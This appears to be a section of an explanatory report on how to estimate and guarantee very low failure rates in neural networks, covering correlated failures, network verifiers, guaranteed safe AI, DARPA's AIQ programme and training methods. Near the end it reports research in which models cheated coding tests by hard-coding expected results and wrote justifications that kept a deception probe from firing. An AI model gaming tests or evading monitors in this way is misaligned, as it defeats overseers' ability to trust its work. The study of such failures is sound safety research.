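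The calculation depends entirely on the programs failing independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For more reliable programs, the experiment would take too long to run. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test them for 100 years and would probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, their estimate of the system's failure rate would be over 300 times too low.

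The same danger applies to mechanistic estimates of rare failures. In the earlier example, a disaster that required three independent one-in-a-million events had an estimated probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If all three events have a common cause that occurs once in a billion runs, the true probability is about 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher. The 3 million samples used for the estimate would almost certainly not reveal the common cause. Because the Alignment Research Center's estimators would assume independence by default, their accuracy on rare failures depends on the explanation including every such connection. An estimator could match the accuracy of sampling and still make this mistake, because sampling would miss the common cause too.

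Suppose, however, that a certain internal signal is strong on one input in 10,000, and that engineers could show from the weights that the model fails only on those inputs. They could then establish an overall failure rate below one in a billion by showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 when the signal is strong. That takes 300,000 graded tests instead of 3 billion. They might have to run 3 billion prompts to find those 300,000, but a program could read the signal and discard the rest ungraded.

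It is hard to show that the model fails only when the signal is strong. If it also fails once in 100 million runs when the signal is weak, it misses the target by a factor of ten, and the 300,000 tests wouldn't reveal this. Engineers can't rule out such failures with an intervention that shows the signal matters on average. They would need a proof that the rest of the network can't cause the failure, or an estimate accurate to one part in a billion. Compact proofs and low probability estimation are attempts to provide these, but neither has yet worked on anything close to a modern language model.

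Understanding a network's internals can't correct a mistaken assumption about the distribution of prompts it will receive. Imagine a model that fails on 10% of prompts about an obscure drug and on nothing else. If engineers assume that one prompt in 100,000 will be about the drug, even a perfect analysis of the network will give a failure rate of one in a million. If the model then becomes popular with pharmacists, and 1% of prompts are about the drug, the actual rate will be one in 1,000.

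An engineer can allow for some error in D. If no input is more than k times as common in real use as in D, the real failure rate is at most k times the rate on D. In the example, k would have to be 1,000, so a target of one in a million in use would require a rate of one in a billion on D. An engineer who had a complete explanation could also recalculate the failure rate for any new distribution without new tests, but someone would first have to notice the change, which in the example means noticing that pharmacists had started using the model. No value of k covers an attacker who can repeat a failing prompt at will, so a target that allows for attackers has to hold for every input they could send.

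### Programs that verify networks

Since well before language models became popular, researchers have been building programs that prove statements about a network's behaviour on every input in a given range. For example, suppose a network receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), and an engineer wants a proof that the output never exceeds 0.6.

1. The verifier first works out the range of each part separately. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the output must lie between −0.5 and 1. This is true but too loose to prove the claim.
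2. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on.
3. Below 0.5 the second term is 0, so the output is x and is at most 0.5. Above 0.5 the output is x − (x − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5. The claim holds in both cases, so the proof is complete.

Each ReLU that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, and 50 of them could produce about 10¹⁵. Good verifiers avoid most of these splits by computing tighter ranges, but the problem is NP-hard, so they will fail on some networks.

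In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of networks designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU neurons. One property was that the network would not advise any manoeuvre if the other aircraft was far enough away. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. The field's annual competition has included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though the tasks allow only small changes to an image, sometimes to just a few pixels. The transformers in the competition have been far smaller.

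The number of weights can therefore be a misleading guide to how hard a network is to verify. Proving something about a large network on images close to a given one is much easier than proving it about a small network on all possible images. The property also has to be written as a formula, such as "the score for 'stop sign' stays the highest". Nobody has a formula for whether a paragraph is dangerous, so a bigger verifier would not by itself solve the problem for language models.

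### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal is to prove things about an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a system with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, and other people can check this proof. For an AI that operates a dam, for example, the world model might describe how rain and the gates change the water level, and the specification might limit the probability of a flood.

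In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. The threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve bodies and societies that nobody can describe accurately enough for a proof. Even if somebody knew the rules governing them, they would have to measure the starting conditions in great detail.

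Supporters can reply that a world model need only cover a range of possibilities, such as any rainfall up to twice the record. The guarantee then holds as long as reality stays within that range. This seems workable for a dam. For an AI that talks to people, a range wide enough to include everything they might do would probably rule out almost every useful action, because someone could respond badly to it.

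The largest project in this tradition has since changed direction. Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI systems that could use its mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped selecting a team because frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme is instead extending the tools, originally meant for systems that control physical equipment, to areas such as software and hardware verification.

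His leading idea for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall to protect connections such as those between parts of a power grid. He attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to Dickson's objection. But the objection is much weaker against a firewall, whose inputs and correct behaviour can be written down exactly.

Engineers can avoid having to verify a network by having it write a program along with a proof that the program meets its specification. They use the program only if a small, trusted checker accepts the proof. They need to trust the checker and the specification, but they don't need to know how often the network fails or why. This approach works only for outputs that people can specify formally, which includes a lot of software but not medical advice or most conversation.

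### DARPA's attempt to predict performance

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding a more direct attempt to predict what networks will do. Its *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ) page says that a model's answer to a test question may change if someone simply rewords the question. The AIQ programme tests the hypothesis that mathematics combined with better measurement can guarantee when a model will show an ability and when it won't.

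DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the call for proposals, divides the work into three levels:

- For specific problems, researchers use a model's results on some questions to predict its results on others. Their predictions should be within 5% of the test value.
- For classes of problem, they predict performance across a whole ability, such as a type of reasoning, and on combinations of abilities.
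- For what DARPA calls natural classes, they work backwards from a class of problems to the architecture that suits it best. One example question is whether Llama or Phi-2, two open language models, would be better at logical reasoning.

The last of these, choosing the better of two existing models, is the closest to designing a network for a purpose, though it is still far from specifying a new model. Researchers would not reach this comparison until the second of two 18-month phases.

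The 5% requirement works for predicting abilities but not rare failures. If a model gets 80% of new questions right, any prediction from 76% to 84% would meet it. But a prediction that a model will never fail would also meet it, whether the model actually fails once in a million runs or once in 25.

One set of teams develops the theories and another tests them. Kitware, a software company, announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that it had a $3.7 million contract to test the theories on full-scale models. *MAGNET*, a paper on the testing software, describes a structured card for each theoretical claim. A claim might hold only under certain assumptions, so the software runs experiments to check whether the guarantee holds.

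The programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, reviewed its first year in a July 2026 conference keynote, *Combining theory and benchmarks*. He described the evaluation of AI models as almost entirely empirical, with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". According to Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), the keynote also covered work that uses AI to translate the programme's theories into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Such checks would catch errors in the mathematics, but a correct theorem can still rest on assumptions that real models violate. DARPA does not appear to have published any measurements of how accurate the theories' predictions are.

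### Training towards a target

Developers can already use scaling laws to plan for a target loss, but planning for a target behaviour is harder. The clearest case of training a network to meet a provable specification comes from image classification. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) calculated ranges like those in the example above at every training step and adjusted the weights to improve the worst result within them. For about 92% of test images of handwritten digits, they could prove that the network gave the right answer even if every pixel changed by up to 30% of its full range. For small colour photographs, they could prove this for only about 32% of test images, with pixel changes of up to about 3%. Networks trained this way are also less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary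 networks.

This method requires no knowledge of features or circuits. More recent work uses such knowledge to influence behaviour that nobody can write as a formula. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment, the bad behaviour that can spread from training on insecure code. They looked for directions in a model's activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they removed each such direction d from the activations h:

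h ← h − (h · d)d

The model therefore had to learn the coding task without using those concepts. When the researchers later ran it normally, it gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers as a model fine-tuned in the usual way, and it was no worse at the coding task. But someone had to choose the directions, so the method works only against side effects that people can anticipate or recognise.

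To limit unwanted traits such as sycophancy, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, added a trait's direction to a model while fine-tuning it on data that encouraged the trait. The added direction already produced the trait, so fitting the data required less change to the weights. When the researchers stopped adding the direction, the trait was weaker than it would have been after fine-tuning without it. Subtracting the direction after fine-tuning also reduced the trait, but did more damage to the model's general knowledge.

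Goodfire has used internal signals as a reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained probes on a Google model with 12 billion weights to recognise claims the model was likely to have made up. They then used the probes to supply rewards for reinforcement learning, which taught the model to correct or withdraw such claims. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, and its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

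These improvements are useful but small compared with the targets in the table above. A 58% reduction divides the failure rate by about 2.4. A developer who started with one failure in 100 and wanted one in a million would need eleven reductions of that size in a row, and there is no reason to expect each to work as well as the one before. All three studies measured an average improvement after training, and none set a failure rate in advance and used internal findings to choose the training that would reach it.

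Rewarding a model for what a probe detects also risks teaching it to fool the probe. Goodfire reduced this risk by running its probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not change the activations that the probes read. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, using coding tasks in which models could cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. When they penalised models for setting off a deception probe, some kept cheating and wrote justifications that kept the probe from going off. In other cases, the model's representations drifted during training until the probe stopped working, even without a penalty. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is honest because a probe detects no deception. The models did become honest when the penalty was large enough and there was a strong enough limit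 on how far they could move from their original behaviour.

A different approach is to choose the training data so that a particular internal structure develops. *Patterning* (2026) treats this as interpretability in reverse. Researchers first measure how strongly each part of a network's structure responds to small changes in the mix of data. These responses form a table, χ, and a change in the data, Δd, changes the structure by roughly Δs = χΔd. Researchers then choose the Δs they want and solve for Δd.

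Suppose one unit of one kind of text strengthens a network's first structure by 2 units and its second by 1, while one unit of another kind strengthens both by 1. To strengthen the first structure by 1 unit and leave the second unchanged, a developer would add one unit of the first kind of text and remove one unit of the second. In a small language model, changing the weight given to different training text in this way sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit. In another experiment, small networks learned to judge sequences of brackets from data that fitted more than one rule, and the researchers could select which rule a network learned.

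An engineer could take all three steps in the bracket task. The target might be that the network never accepts a wrongly nested sequence of up to 20 brackets. The engineer would choose data that favours the nesting rule, then check the finished network on all 2.1 million sequences up to that length. In a language model, however, the table of responses describes only small changes in the data. Researchers would also first have to know which structure produces the behaviour they want, and nobody yet knows this for helpfulness or honesty.

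Whichever method developers use, they will probably miss the target at first, change the training and try again. Each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so they need more tests. A network that fails at exactly the maximum rate p has a 5% chance of passing 3/p tests. If a developer trains 20 versions that all fail at this rate, and tests each on new prompts, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. To keep that chance below 5%, each version must pass about 6/p tests, or 6 million for a target of one in a million. If the developer reuses the same prompts, the calculation no longer applies, because the training may have fixed the failures on those prompts and left others in place.
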